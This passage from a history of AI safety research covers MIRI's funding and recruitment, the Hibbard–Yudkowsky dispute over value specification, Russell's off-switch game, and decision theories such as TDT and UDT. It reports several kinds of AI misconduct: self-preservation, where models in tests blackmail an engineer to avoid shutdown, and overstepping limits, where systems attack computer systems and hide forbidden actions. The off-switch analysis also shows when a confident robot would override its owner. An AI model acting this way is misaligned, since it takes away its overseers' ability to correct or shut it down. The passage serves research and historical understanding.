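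Karnofsky next complained that the Institute had simply assumed advanced AI would be an agent, meaning a program that calculates the best action and carries it out. He thought advanced AI could instead work as a tool, which would be safer. A tool only calculates and displays the best option, as Google Maps displays a route but does not drive the car. If he was right, both specifying an AI's values and finding the correct rule for its decisions would be much less urgent. In earlier emails with Karnofsky, Tallinn had replied that anyone could turn a powerful tool into an agent by attaching a simple program that queried it for the best action and then carried that action out. Karnofsky also considered the Institute's scenario too specific, since less general AI might first change the world so much that any theory written in 2012 would be useless.

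Karnofsky also complained that the organisation's staff published little research and spent their time on LessWrong posts and on teaching people to reason better. A thief had taken $118,803 from the organisation in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Karnofsky recommended that donors withhold their money.

Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, agreed with many of Karnofsky's complaints, especially those about past competence. In 2013 the Institute became MIRI and made technical research its main activity, which answered the complaint that its work had little to do with its goals. But this research was still about the theory of idealised agents, which was not the direction Karnofsky's technical arguments suggested. It is also hard to credit him with the whole reorganisation, because when he wrote, the Institute was already turning its courses on reasoning into a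 separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

By 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy and could offer MIRI far more money than its early donors had. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Four technical advisers, Christiano, Steinhardt, Olah and Amodei, reviewed most of them, as did eight outside academics. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. The reviewers generally found the work difficult but unimpressive, with one exception. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Its advisers agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came from deep learning within twenty years.

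Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It still gave $500,000 because it was unsure of its own judgement, valued having people in the field who thought very differently, and wanted to recognise MIRI's early writing on aligning an AI's values. MIRI (2016) announced the award as its largest grant so far, shortly after Blake Borgeson donated $300,000.

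| Date | Donor | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Peter Thiel | Up to $100,000 | Matched gifts from others |
| 2016 | Blake Borgeson | $300,000 | Single donation |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $500,000 | One year |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $3,750,000 | Three years |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $2,652,500 | Two years, in addition to the 2017 grant |
| 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $7,703,750 | General support |

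Open Philanthropy's strong reservations may have contributed to MIRI's move towards machine learning. MIRI announced a second agenda, on machine learning, in May 2016, a few months before the grant. It had been talking to Open Philanthropy's staff for years, so it may have anticipated what they would like. But Open Philanthropy was not confident that MIRI would be good at the new work, which overlapped more with what other researchers were doing.

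The next grant is better evidence, because it rewarded the older agenda. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) cites a very positive review of "Logical Induction" by an outstanding machine learning researcher. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of MIRI's approach as a whole, but now saw a reasonable chance that the research would prove extremely valuable. It also worried less about seeming to endorse MIRI, because it had made several other grants in the field by then. It increased its support to $3.75 million over three years and aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

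MIRI could have carried on without its first grant from Open Philanthropy. It was spending about $2 million a year, had at least $2.4 million in reserve and expected between $1.6 million and $2 million from other donors in 2016. Donors who already believed in its agenda had kept it going, and Open Philanthropy's money then let it grow. Wei Dai needed no donors. He once told Yudkowsky that he could ignore academic status because he worked on whatever interested him without outside funding, which Yudkowsky could not do.

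Donors may have changed the field more than they changed MIRI. Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers guessed that safety research would do best in close contact with the most advanced AI, and Open Philanthropy could fund other groups that worked that way. But their judgement was not independent of the network. Christiano, the most optimistic of the four advisers about MIRI, had worked with it. Open Philanthropy thought he might understand the problem better than the others because he had considered it longest, but it avoided MIRI's older papers partly because some might include his work.

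### Whom the Institute wanted

In 2003 Yudkowsky published "So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer", describing the people he hoped to hire to build a self-improving AI. Jeff Kaufman quotes parts of it in *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017). Yudkowsky wanted "True Hackers" with a record of reliable work, probably in Java, and warned that there might be few places for people who were not geniuses. He was tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful", though he would not permanently disqualify anyone for having one. He admitted that he had written much of the page to scare people away, and said that the right people would need only a hint.

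The page put some people off, including one machine learning researcher who told Kaufman years later that a crank had obviously written it. Kaufman at first thought it was a parody. When he asked Yudkowsky about it in 2017, Yudkowsky compared it to an old scientific paper that its author would no longer write but would not retract.

A few years later, a LessWrong reader suggested recruiting from Google, Intel and the American military research agency DARPA. Yudkowsky replied that they were "not nearly high-end enough". He now wanted winners of mathematics and programming olympiads and a few older stars. Another reader, a doctoral student who had competed in an olympiad, doubted that solving small problems quickly was good preparation for research. A third suggested approaching the olympiad training camps through former participants whom the Institute's supporters already knew.

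The Institute also began a Visiting Fellows programme in June 2009. It paid for flights and board for visits of one week to three months, according to *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*. The *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* offered newcomers a choice of projects, including popular writing, academic papers on the risks of AI, and research on decision theory and other "non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI". The Institute could safely give decision theory to people it hardly knew because it did not think such work would help anyone build a dangerous machine.

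In *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, the Institute said it wanted people who were trustworthy, altruistic and hard-working as well as highly capable. Karnofsky thought the Institute selected too much for people who shared its preconceptions, both in hiring and in deciding whose criticism to take seriously.

The Institute began holding research workshops for mathematicians in November 2012. Christiano developed some of his work on probability and mathematical logic after the first one. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Muehlhauser gave several reasons for moving from strategy to technical research. He believed that nobody else would do the technical work and that some strategic questions could be answered only by trying to design a safe system. He also said that technical work earned more attention from academics and attracted "higher-g thinkers" (people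 of higher general intelligence), whom he then hoped to interest in strategy. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher who also took part in the conversation, was not sure that mathematicians had the best skills for the problem.

Yudkowsky wanted programmers when he planned to write an AI soon, and mathematicians after he decided that the theory had to come first. He changed his plan before he changed whom he recruited, so the mathematicians at the workshops can't have caused the change of plan. But Muehlhauser's remark shows that recruitment also influenced the research, because the Institute preferred technical work partly for the people it would attract. Once they arrived, those people were likely to produce more of it.

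Academics also stayed away by choice, and even those who found the arguments convincing had reputations to protect. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, as saying that until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe". Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some researchers reluctant to work on safety for fear of being associated with MIRI.

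### What surveys can show

LessWrong has surveyed its readers repeatedly since 2009. Scott Alexander ran the early surveys, which had 1,090 respondents in 2011 and 1,195 in 2012. Around nine in ten respondents were men, their average age was in the late twenties, and computing was their most common occupation. When the 2012 survey asked which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100, nearly a quarter chose an engineered pandemic and only about one in seven chose unfriendly AI, the Institute's priority.

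Respondents volunteered, and regular readers with time to spare were probably more likely to do so. Very few were safety researchers. In 2024 the software company AE Studio surveyed researchers more directly, using a questionnaire that included standard personality measures, and about 125 people working on alignment answered. They were also volunteers, and most had entered the field when its main problems were already well known, so their personalities are weak evidence of why a handful of people chose those problems before 2016.

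Even a perfect survey of recruits would not settle whether temperament shaped the agenda, because an agenda attracts people who like it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people read about an agenda that its founders fixed long ago, and that 200 of them love abstract problems. If 30% of those 200 and 3% of the other 800 join, 60 of the 84 recruits will love abstract problems. The trait will then appear in 71% of recruits but only 20% of readers, even though none of the recruits influenced the agenda. If half of the recruits with the trait and a quarter of the others answer a survey, it will appear in 30 of the 36 respondents, or 83%.

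A better comparison would include people who heard the arguments and did not join, or who joined for other reasons. Geoffrey Irving, who later worked on safety at OpenAI, knew of MIRI before he entered the field but disliked its approach. His background in numerical algorithms gave him better intuitions about systems that make small errors. He thought many of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments needed some repair to apply to such systems, but that the repairs weren't hard. A survey of MIRI's recruits would miss him, and a survey of the whole field would count him without showing that he came by a different route. Critics who describe the field as an epistemic community, a network with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, have the same difficulty telling whether members learned these from the group or brought them to it.

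### Why students founded the field

Wei Dai has asked why "a bunch of kids/students" founded the field after Vinge's 1993 essay, rather than someone with established credentials. He took the seven-year delay as a sign that founding it required a rare combination of circumstances. Ngo replied that seven years was not a long time, and that he was not surprised because young people and outsiders usually pioneer new fields. Older researchers have more expertise and resources, but he thought these mattered less than their having absorbed the existing ways of thinking and having more to lose.

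Wei Dai could think only of counterexamples, fields founded by much more established researchers: cryptography, the theory of computation, algorithmic information theory (which measures complexity by the length of the shortest program), decision theory and game theory. He then asked an AI system who these fields' founders were and what jobs they had held, and posted its answers.

The answers support him on game theory and decision theory. John von Neumann was already an eminent mathematician when he and Oskar Morgenstern, a professor of economics, published their book in 1944. The evidence from cryptography is more mixed. Claude Shannon worked at Bell Labs and Martin Hellman was a professor at Stanford, but Whitfield Diffie had no permanent academic post, and Ralph Merkle began his work as an undergraduate project. Turing was in his early twenties when he wrote his 1936 paper on computation,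 while Alonzo Church, who reached a similar result, was a professor at Princeton. Solomonoff developed algorithmic information theory largely on his own, and Gregory Chaitin, another of its inventors, was very young at the time.

Neither man's generalisation fully fits this list. Wei Dai noticed another problem with his own examples, since all these fields began as fairly narrow mathematical subjects. A young mathematician can prove a theorem that older ones will accept within weeks. Someone who predicted in 1995 that machines would one day threaten humanity had no comparable proof to offer, and a professor who spent years on the prediction would have risked his reputation. Ngo's point about having more to lose therefore seems stronger for AI safety than for new fields in general. But both men's examples are fields that succeeded, and nobody has counted the outsiders who proposed a new field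 and attracted no one.

Turing, Wiener and Good had noticed the danger well before any student did, but the younger people made it their main occupation. Some could do so much sooner than others. Bostrom worried about AI early, but had to finish a doctorate and spend another five years in universities before he could start his institute. Yudkowsky had no academic career to wait for and needed only two co-founders, one of whom could provide the funding.

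## How specifying human values became a central problem

The founders' influence is easier to test for value specification than for decision theory, because people outside the Singularity Institute were writing about value specification too. One of them, the University of Wisconsin computer scientist Bill Hibbard, published a plan in 2001 for making superintelligent machines love people. Developers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then build what these machines had learned into much more powerful machines as their basic motive, rewarding them for human happiness and punishing them for unhappiness.

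Yudkowsky thought this plan would destroy the world if anyone carried it out. In 2004 he had warned that an AI trained to make people smile might acquire a goal it could satisfy by filling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Two years later, in a draft chapter for a book Bostrom was editing, he applied the example to Hibbard by name and extended it to the galaxy.

The chapter supported the example with a story, probably apocryphal, about an American army project to train a neural network to spot tanks in photographs. All the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the rest on sunny days, so the network learned to recognise cloudy weather, a rule that fitted the training examples as well as the intended one. Hibbard's machine would face the same ambiguity. If every smile in its training data belonged to a person, the examples would not determine whether a tiny drawing of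 a smile counts.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason. He objected that Yudkowsky's example required a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face, a distinction even simple neural networks could learn.

Yudkowsky replied on SL4 that Hibbard was judging a machine's stupidity by how far its behavior was from what people want, a mistake Yudkowsky said he had made himself for some years. He argued that a machine runs its program even if the result is something its designers didn't intend. An early AI would be unable to fill space with smiley faces, so nobody would have reason to correct it for counting them as smiles. Once it could, people's frantic frowns would be far outweighed by a vast number of smiley faces. On this view, a machine could tell a drawing from a face perfectly and still count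 both as smiles.

Hibbard had some reason to complain, because he had proposed recognising happiness from several signs and Yudkowsky's example reduced this to counting smiles. By 2004 he had also suggested that the machine keep relearning what happiness looks like, with corrections from whomever it currently recognised as human. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two versions, since a machine with a mistaken idea of a human could take its corrections from the wrong things. Neither man had a working system in which to test for this failure, so each was describing how he imagined such a machine would behave.

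### Friendly AI and extrapolated wishes

Yudkowsky had once been closer to Hibbard's position. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described, at almost book length, how to design an AI that would help people and not harm them. He ruled out any method that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because such methods would eventually fail. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force. These two views did much to make values central, because they left designers with little to work on except the AI's goals.

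Yudkowsky was still fairly optimistic about that part. A sceptic might imagine an AI that is asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous question about prime numbers, and kills everyone by turning the solar system into computing machinery. Yudkowsky replied that this example alarms people only because all of them, including the sceptic, can see that the AI's behaviour is unfriendly. He thought that if designers could build an AI that fully understood how people make such judgements, they might not need to compromise on anything. He even hoped for an AI that would act well when all its programmers were wrong about what acting well meant.

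Part of his confidence came from treating some moral disagreements as disagreements about facts. He imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both ultimately want fewer accidents, so a Friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and send the cars there. By 2006 he had abandoned the approach, and he told Hibbard that anyone could fairly quote *Creating Friendly AI* as an example of what not to do.

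In the 2004 essay that introduced the smiley faces, Yudkowsky divided the work into three problems. He thought that keeping an AI's goal intact while it rewrote itself was relatively straightforward in theory. Choosing a good goal was harder, and the hardest problem was finding any way to specify a goal that would not automatically lead the AI to wipe out humanity. The smiley faces were an example of this last problem, as was an AI that wants people to press its reward button and ends up filling space with ever larger records of its own reward. MIRI later spent years on the first problem, which he had ranked as the easiest.

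Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition" as the AI's goal. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him. Yudkowsky therefore argued that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and act where those wishes agree.

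Agreement depended on how strong and clear people's preferences were, as well as how many people held them, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. The AI would need less agreement, and less confidence in its predictions, to prevent something than to bring something about. For example, if our distant future selves valued cheesecake greatly for reasons we could not understand, that might justify protecting the world's cheesecakes but not filling people's lives with them. When people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the AI was supposed to leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut itself down.

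Yudkowsky discouraged readers from dwelling on any of this. He compared arguing about an AI's goals to planning the victory party before the revolution, and said that attention goes to whatever is easiest to argue about. If he was right, the subject became so prominent partly because anyone can have an opinion about what humanity should want, but few people can contribute to a theory of how a program keeps its goals while rewriting itself.

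### Value loading

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called the task of getting an artificial agent to pursue a value as a final goal "value loading". His version of the smiley-face example was a machine that, when told to make us smile, might paralyse our facial muscles into permanent grins. A machine told to make us happy might put electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains.

Bostrom then compared ways of loading a value into a machine, much as he had separated and named his theses about minds. Programmers could try to write the value out in full, but nobody has defined happiness or justice in terms a computer can use. They could breed programs and keep the ones that behaved well, but programs with many different goals can behave well in tests. He saw more promise in giving the machine a fixed aim that it only partly understood at first, such as doing whatever best satisfies certain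 human values, and letting it gather evidence about what those values are.

He also argued that designers would have to give a machine the right goal before it could understand what that goal meant. A machine too simple to understand human values can't adopt them. One that understands them may already have other goals and, by the argument that agents protect their goals, will resist attempts to change them. Anyone who accepted this had a strong reason to work on the problem early, since waiting for more intelligent machines would make it harder.

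### Russell and the off switch

Russell came to the problem from ordinary AI research. He studied physics at Oxford, took a doctorate in computer science at Stanford and joined Berkeley in 1986. In 1998 he proposed inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes behaviour and works out what reward that behaviour serves, rather than learning how to behave from a reward supplied by a designer. Russell and Ng developed the idea in 2000, and hoped it would help to explain how animals and people learn. It might also help with tasks such as driving, where people can demonstrate good performance much more easily than they can write down a reward for it.

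In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), he and three Berkeley colleagues later made this into a theory of how to align a machine with a person. They pointed out that a robot should not simply copy the wants it observes. A robot that watches people in the morning should learn that they want coffee, but not want coffee itself. They proposed a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, based on what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is.

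In one of their examples, the person and the robot make paperclips and staples. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she does what would be best on her own, she makes two staples, and the robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.51, or about 46.9. If she makes one of each, the robot can infer that she is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, for a total of 51. She gives up a little value on her own turn to teach the robot her preferences. Earlier methods did not account for this teaching because they were based on the assumption that the person would act as if no robot were watching.

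*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) states Russell's proposal as three principles. The robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

The second principle gives the robot a reason to let people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let its owner decide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot thinks an act has a 60% chance of being worth +1 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −2. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2), or −0.2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the owner knows the act's true value, she will allow it if it is good and stop it if it is bad,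 so letting her decide is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.6 on average, which makes it the robot's best option.

Deferring makes sense only if the robot treats her decision as information. If it thought she pressed the switch at random half the time, deferring would be worth half of −0.2, or −0.1, so it would do better to switch itself off. If it ignored its uncertainty and took −0.2 as the value of the act, a simplification designers of such systems can often make without loss, it would see nothing to learn from her.

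People also make mistakes, and a robot that accounts for this has less reason to defer. The table compares the first robot with one that is 99% sure the act is good.

| Robot's belief about the act | Act at once | Switch itself off | Defer to someone who never errs | Defer to someone who decides wrongly 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 with probability 0.6, −2 with probability 0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.46 |
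| +1 with probability 0.99, −2 with probability 0.01 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

The first robot defers in both cases. The second gains only 0.02 by deferring to a perfect judge, and it prefers to act alone once the person's error rate passes about 2%. Sometimes that is the right decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But a robot can also be confident and wrong, and then the same reasoning would lead it to override someone who had noticed its mistake. A robot that keeps learning about its owner will usually grow more confident, so its reason to defer may weaken as it becomes more capable.

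### What each of them had read

Applying the test of independent discovery to these proposals requires knowing what each person had read.

Wiener is the clearest case because he published his warning about machines with the wrong purpose in 1960, nineteen years before Yudkowsky was born, so he cannot have learned of the problem from any of the founders. Yudkowsky might have learned of it from Wiener, directly or through others. If so, only Wiener's discovery is evidence that the subject leads people to the problem.

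All three drew on stories about requests that go wrong. Wiener used the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the apprentice nearly drowns. Yudkowsky wrote of three wishes from a genie's bottle, and Russell's group began with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. Because of this shared source, the three discoveries were less independent of one another. But nearly everyone knows such stories, so it is also less likely that noticing the problem took a particular kind of founder.

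Omohundro is a much weaker independent witness. He reasoned from the economic theory of rational choice, but in his 2008 paper he thanked Yudkowsky, Shulman and Legg, among others, for discussing its ideas with him. His main conclusion was also different. He described drives towards self-protection and resources, which explain why a badly chosen goal would be dangerous but not why a good one is hard to specify.

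In the first edition of their textbook, in 1995, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig asked what would happen if AI succeeded, but they did not treat human values as a research problem. Russell's 1998 work on inferring rewards predates the Institute, and he was not trying to prevent a catastrophe. The textbook's third edition, dated 2010, discussed Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky. By 2016, one paper from Russell's group cited Wiener and Bostrom, and another cited Turing, Omohundro and Soares. Russell had found for himself that rewards are hard to write down, but he knew the founders' work by the time he made this the basis of a safety agenda.

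The Berkeley work also influenced people around MIRI. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the Berkeley result to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. The paper grew out of a MIRIx workshop, one of a series of local research meetings that MIRI supported. Because the two groups were by then influencing each other, a new result from either was no longer independent evidence that the subject itself leads researchers to the problem.

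Better independent evidence comes from outside AI. In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr published "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B", about organisations that pay for one thing and want another. Economists call the general difficulty the principal-agent problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that, unlike an employee, who has desires of his own, a machine goes wrong only because its designer could not describe the correct reward. Even so, people who had never worried about superhuman machines knew that a powerful incentive tied to a poor measure gives bad results.

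Some people did not find the problem worrying. Arthur Samuel, whose draughts-playing program Wiener had discussed, published a refutation in *Science* a few months after Wiener's article, writing that a machine is not a genie and has no will of its own. For the next few decades, most AI researchers wrote objectives for their programs and revised those objectives when the results were silly. Russell and Norvig's textbook described a vacuum-cleaning robot that earns its reward by dumping dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. Most readers presumably took this as a lesson in choosing rewards carefully, not as a reason to fear for humanity. Yudkowsky himself had missed the danger for years, until he stopped believing that a superintelligence would be moral.

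The problem was therefore easy to notice, but the founders took it more seriously than others who noticed it.

### The problem and its form

One can accept all this and still think that the founders gave the problem an artificial form. They pictured an agent maximizing an explicit utility function. Anything the function leaves out is worth nothing to such an agent, which will sacrifice it for the slightest gain elsewhere. On this picture one omission can ruin the world, so human survival depends on specifying values correctly. If advanced AI were more like Karnofsky's tool, which only displays its answers, people could ignore the bad answers that a poor objective produced. In something closer to Hanson's economy of many competing machines, rivals and laws would limit the damage.

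The founders shared this picture with others, though. Wiener's war machine followed explicit rules for winning. The reinforcement learning that Hibbard and Russell used also separates an agent's goals from its means of achieving them, and Hibbard pointed out that Yudkowsky made the same separation. This separation is close to the orthogonality thesis, and Hibbard treated it as ordinary AI practice. If relying on utility functions was a prejudice, most of AI and economics shared it, so the temperaments of a few people on mailing lists don't explain it well.

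The researchers' training better explains the differences between versions of the problem. Soares and his colleagues at MIRI, like Russell's group, stated it in terms of an agent maximising utility. In their work on the shut-down button, Soares and his colleagues started from a known utility function, and at best they could make the agent indifferent to being shut down. Russell had spent much of his career on machines that act under uncertainty. His group made the utility function itself uncertain, which gave the robot an incentive to keep its off switch.

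Yudkowsky's own contribution was the scale of the problem he posed. He asked for a goal fit for the most powerful thing in the solar system, one that covered everything people might come to value and was right the first time. Russell's group wrote about self-driving cars and personal assistants as well as the long-term future, and its methods would be useful even if no machine ever became dangerous. Yudkowsky's requirements follow from the expectation that one AI would improve itself far beyond everybody else, not from Wiener's argument. A person who rejected that expectation could accept the smiley-face argument and still work on something else.

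By Yudkowsky's account, Hibbard considered Friendly AI a fairly easy theoretical problem and thought the main difficulty was political. Researchers who shared his priorities would still have studied how machines learn what makes people happy, but they would probably have put more effort into who controls the machines. They would have treated the smiley faces as a technical fault to fix along the way.

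### Language models and human values

The founders argued about machines that nobody had built, but since about 2020 developers have had language models, which learn from huge amounts of human writing and can discuss right and wrong quite fluently. In October 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued on LessWrong that GPT-4 could already judge outcomes about as sensibly as most people, and that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others had expected this to be much harder. Yudkowsky and his colleagues answered that they had always expected a capable AI to understand human values, and that the difficulty was making it act on them.

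Yudkowsky's early writing supports both sides. In 2006 he was already mocking the idea that a superintelligence would be safe because it would know what its designers really meant, so he did not adopt the distinction between knowing and caring to avoid an awkward fact. But in 2001 he thought that an AI that fully understood human judgement might need no compromises in its design. He also attributed the smiley faces to training examples that could not settle what counts as a smile, which is a failure to convey an idea. Someone who asks a language model today whether Hibbard wanted a galaxy of smiley faces will get the right answer, and developers can use such answers in training, which they could not do in 2006.

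Bostrom's timing problem has also eased. Language models understood a good deal about human values well before they were powerful enough to resist being changed. A developer can therefore explain the intended values to a model in ordinary language, as Anthropic does in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). The document, which Anthropic uses in training, describes the character the company wants its model Claude to have, and it reads much more like a letter of advice than a utility function.

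In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned". Given a choice between the extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus and that of an average person, evhub would find the decision close and probably pick Claude. But evhub remains very worried about more capable systems.

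Experiments have begun to show which ways of teaching values work. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested Claude models in fictional dilemmas, including one in which a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced its misbehaviour only from 22% of cases to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

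They then tried training on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. These conversations looked much less like the test, but they matched the best result of the direct training with about one twenty-eighth as much data. The resulting model also did better on a broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

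The weak result from demonstrations is roughly what one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument against Hibbard, because examples of good behaviour fit many rules besides the intended one. The success of reasons and advice is more encouraging than one would expect from that argument. It also depends on a kind of machine neither man was discussing, one that has absorbed a great deal of human discussion of morality before anyone tries to give it a goal.

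Some evidence suggests that a model can still know what people value without caring about it. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the test scenario had another name, as if its training had attached good conduct to a character called Claude. Some models gave one answer when asked what Claude believes and another when asked what they themselves believe. The researchers also do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewards cheating.

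Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic about such training. He writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do. The systems that tried to hide these actions probably understood that people had forbidden them.

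## Why the Singularity Institute worked on decision theory

An AI with perfectly specified values would still need a rule for choosing what to do. The well-known rules agree in most situations, but they disagree when somebody can predict the agent's choice or when the agent has to deal with a copy of itself. People seldom face such situations, but a program might face them every day, because anyone who has its source code can copy it or run it beforehand to see what it will do. The internalist explanation of the Singularity Institute's interest in decision theory starts from this difference between programs and people.

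### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in 1969. A being that is very good at predicting people offers a woman two boxes. She can see $1,000 in one. The other is closed and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the closed box alone or take both. The predictor has already put the million in the closed box if it expected her to take only that one, and left it empty if it expected her to take both.

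Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. If the woman follows EDT, she treats her choice as evidence of what the predictor did. Taking only the closed box is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. She therefore takes only the closed box, and would do the same with any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time.

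If she follows CDT, she reasons that nothing she does now can change what is in the closed box. If q is the probability that it contains the million, taking it alone is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. She therefore takes both and usually leaves with $1,000. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) quotes the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who defended this choice by arguing that if a good predictor decides to reward irrational people, irrational people will naturally end up richer.

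EDT also has problem cases. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a gene makes people want to chew gum and also makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses, but the gum itself protects them. Among carriers, 89% of chewers die of an abscess, compared with 99% of abstainers. Among everyone else, the figures are 8% and 11%. Everyone should therefore chew gum. But suppose that 95% of chewers and 5% of abstainers carry the gene (these shares are invented for illustration). Then about 85% of chewers die and only 15% of abstainers, so a follower of EDT avoids gum because chewing it would be evidence that she has the gene. Some defenders of EDT reply that she would already have this evidence from noticing her craving for gum, so chewing would add nothing to it.

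The prisoner's dilemma against a copy produces the same conflict as Newcomb's problem. Two identical programs must each cooperate or defect without communicating. Each gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. A program that follows CDT defects, since defecting earns it one more point whatever the other does. Its copy does the same, so both get 1. But identical programs in identical situations will make the same choice, so the only possible results are 5 each and 1 each.

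### Choosing for every copy

In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky explained the idea behind TDT with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, that are both multiplying 123 by 456. Anyone who sees 56,088 on the Martian display knows at once what the other one shows, though no signal has had time to travel between them. An ordinary causal diagram can't represent this if the observer already knows exactly how both machines work. Yudkowsky therefore added the result of the multiplication to the diagram as if it were a cause of both displays.

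An agent that follows TDT treats its own decision in the same way. It considers each possible result of its reasoning and works out what would happen if that result occurred everywhere the reasoning takes place, including inside a predictor's simulation. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, it compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box. It cooperates with its copy, and it still chews gum because no result of its reasoning affects who carries the gene.

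Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asked readers to imagine being the decision procedure of an AI. The procedure receives all the AI's memories and observations as input and must choose an output. Under the theory that became UDT, it chooses the output with the best consequences across all possible worlds that might contain the procedure, including those that its observations seem to rule out.

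A puzzle Vladimir Nesov posted on LessWrong a few months earlier shows why this matters. In Wei Dai's version, an agent has $100 and somebody tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the agent must decide whether to hand over the $100. If it lands tails, the agent receives $10,000, but only if it would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100, or $5,050, and a policy of refusing is worth $100. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses $100. A TDT agent takes the result into account and refuses, while a UDT agent pays because it chooses the policy that was best before the toss.

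| Rule | Newcomb's problem | Protective gum | Dilemma with a copy | Coin has landed heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Takes both boxes | Chews | Defects | Refuses |
| EDT | Takes one box | Avoids gum | Cooperates | Refuses |
| TDT | Takes one box | Chews | Cooperates | Refuses |
| UDT | Takes one box | Chews | Cooperates | Pays |

### Agents that rewrite themselves

Self-modification gave the Institute a reason to think that lives could depend on such cases, which philosophers had debated for forty years without thinking so. An agent is reflectively stable if it would not rewrite its own way of deciding even if it could, and an agent that follows CDT is not reflectively stable. Suppose an AI that follows CDT expects to face Newcomb's problem next week. If it rewrites itself today so that it will take one box, this will cause the predictor to put the million in the box. By the AI's own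 standards, rewriting itself is worth $1,000,000 and staying the same is worth $1,000. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers it uncontroversial that anyone who can bind herself to taking one box before the prediction should do so.

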